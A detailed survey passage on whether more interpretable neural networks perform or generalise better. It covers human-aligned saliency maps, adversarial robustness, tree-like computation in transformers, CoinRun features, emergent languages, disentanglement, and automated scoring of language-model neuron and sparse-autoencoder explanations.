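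In a later comparison of hundreds of networks, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that the match with ClickMe maps improved with accuracy up to the level of a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. That network's heatmaps captured about half the variance in the human maps. Above that accuracy, the match dropped steeply. This may explain why the Waikato group found a positive correlation, since its seven networks were all from DenseNet's generation or older. The drop also resembles Olah's prediction that concepts become alien beyond human-level performance, although a network can look in unexpected places and still use concepts that people would understand.

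The trade-off isn't inevitable. Fel and colleagues trained four networks with an extra loss term that penalises differences between the network's gradient map and the ClickMe map, a method they call harmonization. In a vision transformer, the match with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved in similar ways, while EfficientNetB0 gained very little accuracy. Unlike Shen and colleagues, who fine-tuned networks to raise IIS, Fel and colleagues checked whether the training recipe alone could explain the gains. Without the human maps, VGG16 and ResNet50 only matched their published accuracy. They don't report this check for the vision transformer, which benefited most. In *Measuring Self-Supervised Representation Quality for Downstream Classification Using Discriminative Features*, Kalibhat, Narang and colleagues (2024) strengthened features that appear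 mostly in correctly classified images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by up to 3.7%, and the heatmaps agreed better with masks of the relevant parts of the picture.

How one measures the match can decide the result. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared heatmaps with eye-tracking data on three tasks. In one experiment they trained a vision transformer fully on each task and compared it with a version whose pretrained main part they kept frozen:

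| Task | Accuracy, full / frozen | Jensen–Shannon similarity, full / frozen | Pearson's r, full / frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 87.59% / 83.71% | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Chest X-rays | 81.31% / 73.83% | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.16 / −0.04 |
| Facial expressions | 97.85% / 70.17% | 0.54 / 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.28 |

Jensen–Shannon similarity measures how much two maps overlap after each is scaled so that its values add up to 1. Because this similarity rose on chest X-rays, Stefani and colleagues conclude that accuracy and agreement with human gaze can move in opposite directions. But on all three tasks, the frozen network was less accurate and, by Pearson's r, agreed less with human gaze.

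Jensen–Shannon similarity can be high just because both maps are nearly flat. If people's gaze is split 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.24 across four pixels, and the heatmap is 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24, the similarity is above 0.99 although r is 0. This may be why Vision Mamba, a newer type of network, had the highest similarity on the X-rays (0.82) even though its r was −0.01 and its accuracy was the lowest (63.55%).

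### Why robust networks have readable gradients

The network that best matched the ClickMe maps in the 2025 comparison was an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training means attacking the network throughout training and teaching it to classify the attacked pictures correctly. For a small change δ to a picture x, the effect on the network's outputs is roughly:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

Each row of J(x) is a gradient heatmap, containing the gradient of one output with respect to every pixel. An attacker does the most damage by changing each pixel in the direction given by its gradient.

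A very simple network shows why this affects readability. Suppose a detector for the digit 3 multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Its gradient heatmap is then the same as its weights. Detector A has a weight of 1 on each of the 100 pixels where the strokes lie. Detector B has the same weights plus tiny ones, of 0.05 or −0.05, on 10,000 background pixels. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.03, they can shift A's output by at most 0.03 × 100 = 3, and B's by at most 0.03 × (100 + 500) = 18. The background weights account for 15 of that 18, and they also fill B's heatmap with speckle that obscures the strokes. Adversarial training pushes networks towards weights like A's.

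The speckle may still be useful for ordinary test accuracy. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, cite work by Ilyas and colleagues arguing that networks use patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people and are easy to disrupt. If a network stops using these patterns, it becomes more robust and its gradients become more readable, but it is less accurate on ordinary pictures. Readability would then correlate negatively with ordinary test accuracy and positively with adversarial robustness.

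Most of the early evidence that robust networks have readable gradients came from researchers looking at the maps. In *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on CLIP, a larger kind of model, by further training its image encoder on adversarially altered images without labels. The encoder's heatmaps then concentrated more on relevant parts of the image, and its units matched human concepts better in Network Dissection. These improvements carried over to other datasets and to language models that use CLIP to process images. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that this training makes the encoder rely on fewer input features.

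### Training for readable gradients

Noack and colleagues tested the reverse direction, asking whether a network becomes robust if it learns to have readable gradients. Their loss was:

loss = classification loss − λ₁ · cos(gradient map, target map) + λ₂ · size of gradient map

The cosine is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern. The target maps came from an adversarially trained network and were smoothed with SmoothGrad. The comparisons were target maps from an ordinary network, target maps with scrambled pixels, and a method that only shrinks the gradients. The table gives accuracy on ordinary pictures and on attacked ones, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.20 (digits) or 4/255 (CIFAR-10) on a scale from 0 to 1.

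| Training | Digits, ordinary / attacked | CIFAR-10, ordinary / attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 99.5% / 9.3% | 95.0% / 0.7% |
| Adversarial (milder version) | 99.4% / 73.0% | 90.3% / 59.4% |
| Smaller gradients only | 98.1% / 60.6% | 85.4% / 32.3% |
| Scrambled target maps | 97.3% / 54.4% | 85.7% / 29.2% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 98.0% / 56.0% | 84.4% / 28.0% |
| Maps from a robust network | 98.2% / 66.9% | 85.7% / 46.6% |

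Much of the robustness doesn't depend on readability. Even training with scrambled maps raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.7% to 29.2%, presumably because the loss also shrinks the gradients. Unscrambled maps from a robust network added another 17 points. On digits they added 12.5 points, and as the maps were gradually scrambled, robustness declined steadily even though the gradients kept shrinking. So the pattern of the gradients matters as well as their size.

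The method lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 9 points, twice the drop from the milder adversarial training, and gave less protection. Part of the drop arose because the researchers chose settings to produce similar losses on ordinary pictures across the methods they compared. They don't propose the method as a practical defence, since it requires a robust network to begin with.

That requirement is also the test's main weakness, because the target maps reveal which pixels a robust network relies on, and the new network may simply be copying its robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad maps usually worked better than raw gradients from the same robust network, and that under the strongest attack on digits the new network slightly outperformed both adversarially trained networks (11.5% against 10.9% and 5.5%). But a SmoothGrad map averages 50 gradients, so it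 may also carry more information about the robust network than a single gradient. Noack and colleagues judged the maps' readability by eye and did not test it on people.

Harmonization uses target maps made by people, which would avoid the copying problem. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonized networks also became more like people in their sensitivity to adversarial attacks. To show that the human maps caused this, researchers would need to repeat the training with scrambled ClickMe maps, as Noack and colleagues did with their own target maps.

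## Structure in the network and performance on unfamiliar inputs

Inputs can be unfamiliar because someone has altered them, as with adversarial examples, or because they combine familiar parts in a new way, as in a sentence with a new arrangement of clauses. Some researchers expect networks to handle new combinations better if their inner workings mirror the structure of the task. In several language tasks, networks with more of this structure generalised better, and in a video game, agents with more readable features did better on new levels. But other networks have failed on new combinations despite having well-organised representations, and some with disorganised representations have succeeded.

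### Tree-shaped computation

Linguists describe sentences as trees. In "red apples are delicious", "red" and "apples" form a phrase, which then combines with the rest. A network that worked strictly this way would represent "red apples" identically in every sentence. Transformers, the usual design for language models, don't have this restriction, because a mechanism called attention lets each word's representation take in information from words anywhere in the sentence at every layer.

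Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, measured how close a transformer comes to computing in a tree-like way:

1. Run a sentence through the network and add up the final representations of the words in one span (a run of neighbouring words).
2. Do the same with attention blocked, so that the span receives no information from the words around it.
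3. Measure the distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means that the surrounding words make no difference.
4. Repeat this for every span, then search for the tree whose spans have the smallest total distance. This tree is the network's tree projection.
5. Subtract its total from the average total over all possible trees, and average the result over many sentences.

Write v for the span's ordinary representation, u for the one with attention blocked, and D(S, T) for the total distance over the spans of tree T in sentence S. Then:

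distance = 1 − cos(v, u)

tree score = average over S of [average D(S, T) over all trees − D(S, tree projection)]

"Red apples fell" has two possible trees, one that groups "red apples" first and one that groups "apples fell" first. Suppose the distances for these two spans are 0.1 and 0.5. Every other span occurs in both trees, so the score is the average of 0.1 and 0.5, minus 0.1, which is 0.2. Without the subtraction, a network that made no use of context would look perfectly tree-like, because its distance would be 0 for every span.

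Murty and colleagues proved that the best tree-shaped imitation of the transformer has an error no larger than the total distance for the best trees. A small total therefore guarantees that a good imitation exists, but people might not be able to understand it, since each branching point still holds a long list of numbers.

They trained eight transformers on three tasks: turning artificial sentences into logical formulas (COGS), turning questions about US geography into database queries (GeoQuery), and carrying out nested instructions on lists. The tree score rose during training in seven of the eight. To relate the score to generalisation, they trained a four-layer network five times on each of the first two tasks and saved it at regular intervals. On both tasks, accuracy on new combinations correlated more strongly with the tree score than with accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence. On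 the list task, accuracy on familiar inputs already predicted generalisation perfectly.

Each point is a moment in a training run, so the correlation could arise just because both measures tend to rise during training. The comparison with accuracy on familiar inputs partly guards against this, since that accuracy also rises during training. GeoQuery is better evidence than COGS because the four-layer network trained on it was the only one whose tree score did not gradually rise. Murty and colleagues recommend choosing the most tree-like of several networks with similar accuracy on familiar inputs, but a correlation over whole training runs doesn't directly test that advice.

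### Structure that emerges late in training

In a follow-up, *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used training data that fit two rules equally well. One task was to turn statements into questions. For "The dog does bark", a network can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and both give "Does the dog bark?" The rules differ on "The dog that can swim does bark". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim does bark?", so only a network that has learnt the second, tree-based rule answers correctly.

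Networks reached their best accuracy on familiar sentences early, but accuracy on the new kind kept rising long afterwards. If training stopped when accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off, accuracy on the new kind averaged below 40% for questions and below 50% for a similar task with verb tenses. Longer training raised these averages to nearly 90% and nearly 80%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. It happened most often in networks of intermediate depth and rarely or never in the shallowest and deepest ones.

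The researchers then looked for an internal property that would identify the best depth. Large weights and sparse attention, where each word draws on only a few others, did not. The shallow networks had the largest weights and the sparsest attention, yet never learnt the tree-based rule. Sparse attention may make a network easier to follow, so this is another case where a plausible structural sign of interpretability did not track performance. The tree score identified the best depth on both tasks, but the comparison covered only three depths per task.

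All the networks, including those that failed, had tree projections close to the correct grammar. Murty and colleagues conclude that the successful networks differed from the others in how closely their computation followed a tree, not in whether they had found the right tree.

### Training networks to be more tree-like

Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, tested whether tree structure helps. They added a term to the training loss that uses a grammatical analysis of each sentence and rewards the network for representing each phrase in that analysis independently of its context. They applied this term to a quarter of the attention heads (the parallel attention mechanisms within a layer) in a single layer.

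| Measure | Ordinary training | With the tree term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forming questions, new kind of sentence | 42.1% | 99.6% |
| Changing tense, new kind of sentence | 47.2% | 90.4% |
| SyntaxGym grammar tests | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| Perplexity on familiar text | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| Perplexity on unfamiliar text | 49.1 | 44.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The tree term made predictions slightly worse on familiar text and better on unfamiliar text, except when the model learnt to predict Wikipedia text and the grammatical analyses came from a separate collection. In that case, perplexity on unfamiliar text rose from 331.5 to 411.1, even though the grammar scores improved. Nandi and colleagues suspect that the model had not learnt adequate representations of the analysed sentences.

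The term also gives the network correct grammatical analyses, which ordinary training does not, so the improvement may come from the grammar rather than from tree-like computation itself. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) supports this reading with a different method, in which models generate a tree along with each sentence. Replacing the real trees with ones that always branch left or always branch right made the models worse at predicting text and much worse on grammar tests.

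### Attention patterns that predict a rule

A readable structure can also show how a network will generalise without making it generalise better. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. The training strings fitted either of two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other also requiring the brackets to be properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

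They looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. Of all the networks that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head. The link also held among networks with the same number of layers, so the number of layers alone does not explain it.

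Li and colleagues then made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removed the pattern. Some heads had always attended more to the positions that broke the nesting rule, and networks with these heads became worse at applying the rule. But most networks with a readable head had another type, which switched between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ended. Networks where this type was active on the unfamiliar strings became better at applying the rule when they lost the pattern. Heads of this type were a sign that a network had learnt the rule, even though they interfered with applying it.

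In 79 further networks trained to form questions, a readable head again predicted the tree-based rule, and removing it made almost no difference.

Another limit of deletion tests is that, when run only on familiar inputs, they can miss heads that matter on unfamiliar ones. Removing the attention patterns from the bracket networks lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, despite substantial effects on unfamiliar strings. Across networks, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24.

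### Training diversity in CoinRun

CoinRun generates its levels at random, so researchers can control how varied an agent's training is. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then independently rated eight features of each agent, judging whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its influence on the agent's predictions made sense. The table shows the published figures averaged over agents and raters.

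| Training levels | Success on new levels | Features rated interpretable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

Spearman's coefficient across the seven rows is 0.86, but success rose by 11 points between 100 and 1,000 training levels with no gain in interpretability. The ratings are also noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters did not see the number of training levels but could sometimes guess it. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear.

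The researchers explain this with their diversity hypothesis, which is that networks usually form readable features when their training data are varied and rarely do otherwise. An agent trained on 100 levels can memorise how long each one takes, using background objects to recognise where it is. The features it uses to do this are useless on new levels and make little sense to people. An agent trained on 100,000 levels has to detect coins, enemies and buzzsaws instead, which are objects people recognise, and these detectors also work on new levels. Diverse training data can therefore both improve generalisation and make features more readable.

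The hypothesis applies separately to each level of abstraction, such as colour patterns, objects or the rules of the game. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but reuses a few visual patterns and rules. In line with this, the researchers found readable features mainly in the middle layer, which locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised combinations of colours, and later layers mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

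If diversity explains the whole correlation, readability and success should be unrelated among agents with equally diverse training. In the published figures, the agent that did better on new levels had the higher average rating in three of the seven pairs trained on the same number of levels, and the lower rating in the other four. This gives no sign of a link once diversity is fixed, but the evidence is weak because the differences in success within pairs are small.

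The agent uses its readable features. When the researchers edited a network to remove its buzzsaw feature, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible to the original network raised buzzsaw failures to 32.20%, so the edited network must still have detected buzzsaws in some way the researchers had not identified.

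New CoinRun levels are also a fairly mild test of unfamiliar inputs. The coin is always at the end of the level, for instance, so an agent's success doesn't show whether it is looking for the coin or just heading for the end.

### Languages invented by networks

Diverse training does not always produce a readable code. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) had pairs of networks invent languages. One network saw an object with two to four attributes, such as colour and shape, and sent a short string of symbols. The other had to work out the attributes from the string. The researchers held out a tenth of the attribute combinations for testing, so the networks might train on blue triangles and red circles, then be tested on blue circles.

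In a compositional language, each symbol has its own meaning, as in "blue circle". The researchers found such languages easier to read than the others. One of their measures, positional disentanglement, scores how far each position in the message is devoted to one attribute:

score = average over positions of [I(best attribute) − I(second-best attribute)] / H

Here H is the amount of information the symbol carries, and I is the amount it gives about an attribute. If a symbol carries 2 bits, of which 1.5 concern colour and 0.3 concern shape, its position scores (1.5 − 0.3)/2, or 0.6. Another measure did not depend on the order of symbols, and a third tested whether similar objects received similar messages.

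Accuracy on new combinations rose steeply with the number of possible objects (Spearman's coefficient was 0.86) and became almost perfect with enough of them. This also happened when the number of training examples stayed the same, so variety itself seems to matter, as in CoinRun. But among pairs of networks in the same setting, accuracy had a significant correlation with at least one measure of compositionality in only 4 of 141 settings. With three measures and a 1% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about that many.

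Most settings had no more than ten runs, so a correlation had to reach about 0.8 to count as significant, and moderate correlations could easily have been missed. The spread of scores is more convincing. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, languages with over 98% accuracy had positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72. One of these languages used two symbols that each mostly named one attribute, plus a third that resolved the remaining ambiguities in both. Shuffling the third symbol between messages cut the share of objects identified correctly to 61%.

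Languages with a high positional score usually generalised well, and 90% of those scoring above 0.5 reached an accuracy above 80%. For the measure based on similar messages, the share was only 11%, so whether compositionality is sufficient for generalisation depends on how one defines it.

When Chaabouni and colleagues trained new receivers on the existing languages, the receivers also learnt the more compositional ones faster (a correlation of 0.87 for receivers of the original design) and generalised better from them (0.80). *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) shows that this need not hold for languages that people construct. Its non-compositional languages included some made by rotation, like the mixed lamp and bed detectors described earlier. These could be learnt as quickly as compositional languages or faster, and could generalise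 as well or better, depending on the task.

### Disentangled representations

In a disentangled representation, each number follows one property of the input, such as an object's shape or its horizontal position. This makes the representation easy to read, and it seems as if it should also help a network handle new combinations. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this with variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a few numbers and then redraw it. They used pictures of simple shapes and left different parts of the data out of training:

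- one small group of combinations, such as ellipses of a certain size and angle in one corner;
- every combination of two values, such as all squares on the right-hand side;
- a whole range of one property, such as everything on the right-hand side.

The networks could redraw the missing pictures in the first case but not in the other two, no matter how disentangled the networks were. When the target was a square on the right, the more disentangled networks tended to draw a different shape that had appeared there in the training data, while the less disentangled ones tended to draw a blob in the correct position.

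Nearly all the networks passed the first test and all failed the others, so there was little variation in success to compare with disentanglement. The experiments therefore show that disentanglement is not sufficient for this kind of generalisation, but they don't show that it never helps. The researchers strengthened the evidence that it is not sufficient with a control, in which they gave the part of the network that draws pictures the true properties of each object, which amounts to a perfectly disentangled representation. It had a lower overall error but still could not draw the missing combinations.

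They also tried a task in which networks had to combine properties by copying a property from one picture to another. Lower error is better in the table.

| Left out of training | Disentanglement (0 to 1) | Training error | Error on new combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One small group | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| All combinations of some values | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| A whole range of one property | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

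Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, investigated where the failure occurs in networks with very high disentanglement scores, typically above 0.95. They found that the part that compresses pictures also failed. It often gave an unseen combination, such as a square on the right, nearly the same numbers as combinations from training. The representations were disentangled only for familiar combinations, so a score computed on familiar pictures overstated how well organised they were. Similarly, in the bracket networks, a quarter of the heads that switched between positions on familiar strings behaved differently on unfamiliar ones.

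Other results conflict. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) notes that Montero's study and another study of autoencoders found no correlation, or a negative one, between disentanglement and generalisation, but that both represented each property by a single number. Zheng and Lapata (2021), in *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization*, changed a language network so that it re-encoded the input before producing each new word. Its representations became more disentangled, and it handled new combinations better in translation and in turning sentences into formal meanings. The re-encoding could have helped in other ways, so this doesn't establish that disentanglement caused the improvement.

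*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) says the relationship is still debated. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls it unclear, citing evidence that disentangled networks fail when the properties interact.

Montero and colleagues suggested in 2021 that these failures may occur because a network needs suitable ways of combining properties as well as a representation that separates them. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) makes a similar suggestion about language, where transformers develop partly tree-structured representations but still struggle with new sentence structures.

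## Explanation scores for features of language models

The transformers in the bracket and grammar experiments were small, and the researchers already knew which structure to look for. A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and nobody knows what most of them do, so researchers use other language models to describe them and to score the descriptions. In the first large study, these scores fell as the explained model grew. In a later study of sparse autoencoder features, scores rose with model size, but this also happened in untrained models. The most detailed study of whether high scores are useful keeps the language model fixed, so it cannot show whether more interpretable models are more accurate.

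### Scoring a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model under study on 50,000 pieces of text and pick the 20 that activate a neuron most.
2. Show these to a second model, the explainer, with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word). The explainer writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
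3. Give the description to a third model, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some other text.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

GPT-4 explained and simulated the neurons, mainly those of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

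A high score means the description predicts when a neuron is active, but the neuron may still have little effect on the output. Bills and colleagues also tried replacing a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measuring how the model's output changed. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that this took too many resources to do widely, and that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague.

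### Lower scores for larger models

Bills and colleagues repeated the procedure on models of different sizes. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet" as the model being explained gets larger. Larger language models generally predict text better, so this pattern looks like a trade-off between performance and interpretability. It also fits Nanda's observation that one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones.

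But the decline could have other causes. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, and larger models have more of them. Changing the function that the neurons apply to their inputs improved scores, so scores depend on a model's design as well as its size.

Another possible cause is that single neurons are the wrong thing to explain. In one layer of GPT-2 XL, neurons scored 0.147 on average. Bills and colleagues then searched the same layer for directions with high explanation scores, and those averaged 0.718. This shows that such directions exist, but not that they account for most of what the layer does.

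Scores also depend on the explainer. They rose with the explainer's ability, but GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that an 8-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned to describe its own features described them better than a 70-billion-weight Llama model given similar training. An explainer can therefore describe one model's features better than another's, which may account for some of the difference in scores between two models.

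### Training a sparse autoencoder

Later studies mostly score features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* gives the reasoning behind them: only a small fraction of all concepts matter in any one context, so a few active features should be enough to describe what the model is representing. The autoencoder turns a representation x into a long list of feature activations h, then tries to rebuild x from that list:

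h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

Training adjusts the matrices W_E and W_D and the offsets b_E and b_D. Each column of W_D is the direction of one feature. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt representation, and the second penalises feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and total activity. Suppose an autoencoder could rebuild x from three features with an error of 0.1 and a total activity of 2.0, or from one feature with an error of 0.3 and an activity of 1.2. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.30 and 0.42, so training favours three features. With λ = 0.5, they are 1.10 and 0.90, so training favours one. Some designs, such as TopK, have no penalty on activity and keep only the k most active features.

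An autoencoder's loss does not reward readable features, but researchers hope that sparsity will produce them. An autoencoder's features can also be readable because it leaves out the parts of the representation that are hard to describe. This is a concern about the autoencoders in Colin and colleagues' human tests.

Because autoencoders can have millions of features, researchers needed cheaper scoring methods. In detection scoring, a language model reads a feature's description and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model decides whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI, a research group, estimates that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

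### Feature scores in trained and untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether better language models have more explainable features. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder by fuzzing. Scores rose with model size, the opposite of what Bills and colleagues found for neurons.

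Heap and colleagues then did the same with models whose weights they had randomised, and with copies saved before training. These models are useless at predicting text, but their scores also rose with size, and in many settings came close to those of the trained models. The gap narrowed as the models got larger. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced every input token with fresh random noise.

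Ability therefore can't be the main reason scores rose with size. Heap and colleagues suggest the main reason may be the number of features. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the representation had entries, so larger models got larger dictionaries, whose features may be more specific and easier to identify. The evidence is mixed. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found the highest scores in the largest dictionary it tried for one model, while *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found similar scores across dictionary sizes in the smallest Pythia model.

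Features in the random models tended to fire on one token or a handful, while features in the later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range of tokens, which suggests they were more abstract. A feature that fires only on the word "the" is easy to describe, so a high average score can come from features that would be of little use to a capable model. MIS has the same weakness, since an untrained image classifier scored well on it by responding to colour.

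*The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024) tested another kind of explanation, a list of the words that most influenced a model's answer, on language models of different sizes. On all three datasets, the lists were most faithful for the largest model, meaning that removing the listed words changed its predictions most. But the lists' overlap with the words people had marked as important hardly changed with model size.

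### Interpretability and steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders with more explainable features are also better for steering a model, which means changing its output by adding a feature's direction to its representation. For each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), they trained 30 autoencoders on one middle layer, using five designs at six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token out of 16,384.

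Each set uses a single language model with fixed weights, so the model's accuracy is the same whichever autoencoder the researchers attach. The study therefore tests whether better explanations are more useful, not whether more interpretable networks generalise better.

The interpretability score is a form of detection. A language model sees 15 excerpts of 21 tokens that activate a feature and writes a description. It then gets 14 new excerpts, four chosen because they activate the feature and ten chosen at random, and predicts which ones activate the feature. The feature's score is the share of the 14 that the model judges correctly, and the autoencoder's score is the average over 100 features.

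To compute the steering score, Wang and colleagues added each feature's direction while the model answered ten instructions. They tried six strengths, chose the best using five of the instructions, and tested it on the other five. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F):

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0

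Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. An answer that mentions the concept constantly but is gibberish gets 0.

Across all 90 autoencoders, the two scores had a Kendall's τ of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Leaving ties aside, the two scores ranked about 65% of pairs of autoencoders in the same order. The coefficient was 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-3B, 0.31 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B, though the result for Gemma-2-2B was not statistically significant.

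Like Jiang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also computed τ within groups that share a setting. The relationship was much stronger among sparse autoencoders:

| Active features per token | Kendall's τ |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Their average is 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore come from sparsity affecting both scores. Each group has only 15 autoencoders. The groups also mix all three language models, so they control for less than Jiang and colleagues' groups did.

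Sparsity also changes the interpretability test. If all features fired equally often and independently from token to token, a feature would be active somewhere in about 6% of random excerpts in the sparsest autoencoders and about 66% in the densest. A judge that picked no excerpts would then be right about two thirds of the time for the sparsest autoencoders, but only about a quarter of the time for the densest. Comparing scores across sparsity levels is therefore risky, for much the same reason that Mu and Andreas's IoU scores are hard to compare between text neurons that fire at different rates.

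### Selecting features for their effect on outputs

Many features hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues looked for those that do. They amplified each feature tenfold after the phrase "From my experience," and measured how much the model's confidence in its likeliest next token changed, in either direction. Steering with the features that changed it most worked much better:

| Model | All features | Earlier selection method | Selection by change in confidence |
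| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the earlier method, but the averages in the table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. They also tried several subsets of features for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best, which probably exaggerates the gains.

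After selection, τ was −0.069, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that for the most effective features, interpretability is at best irrelevant. The calculation doesn't support this, because it compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after selection. If selection raises one autoencoder's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40, the second steers better before and after selection, but it gains 100% while the first gains 200%. More interpretable autoencoders tended to start with higher steering scores, which would make their percentage gains smaller. The interpretability scores also described each autoencoder as a whole, not the features selected from it.

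### Noise in the scoring pipeline

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much explanation scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the features. They scored the same features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. For each change they calculated a reliability coefficient:

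reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that almost all the differences between features are noise. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table gives Pythia first and Apertus second. "Simulation" in the table is the token-by-token prediction that Bills and colleagues used.

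| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collection of texts | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random choice of examples | 0.18 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Detection, the kind of score that Wang and colleagues used, was the most stable overall. Fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues mainly used, was unreliable whatever changed. Some of the variation between collections of texts may reflect real differences, since a feature for computer code will look different in an encyclopedia, but variation from the random choice of examples does not. Even with detection, the ten best-scoring features under one random choice of examples overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as chance would predict.

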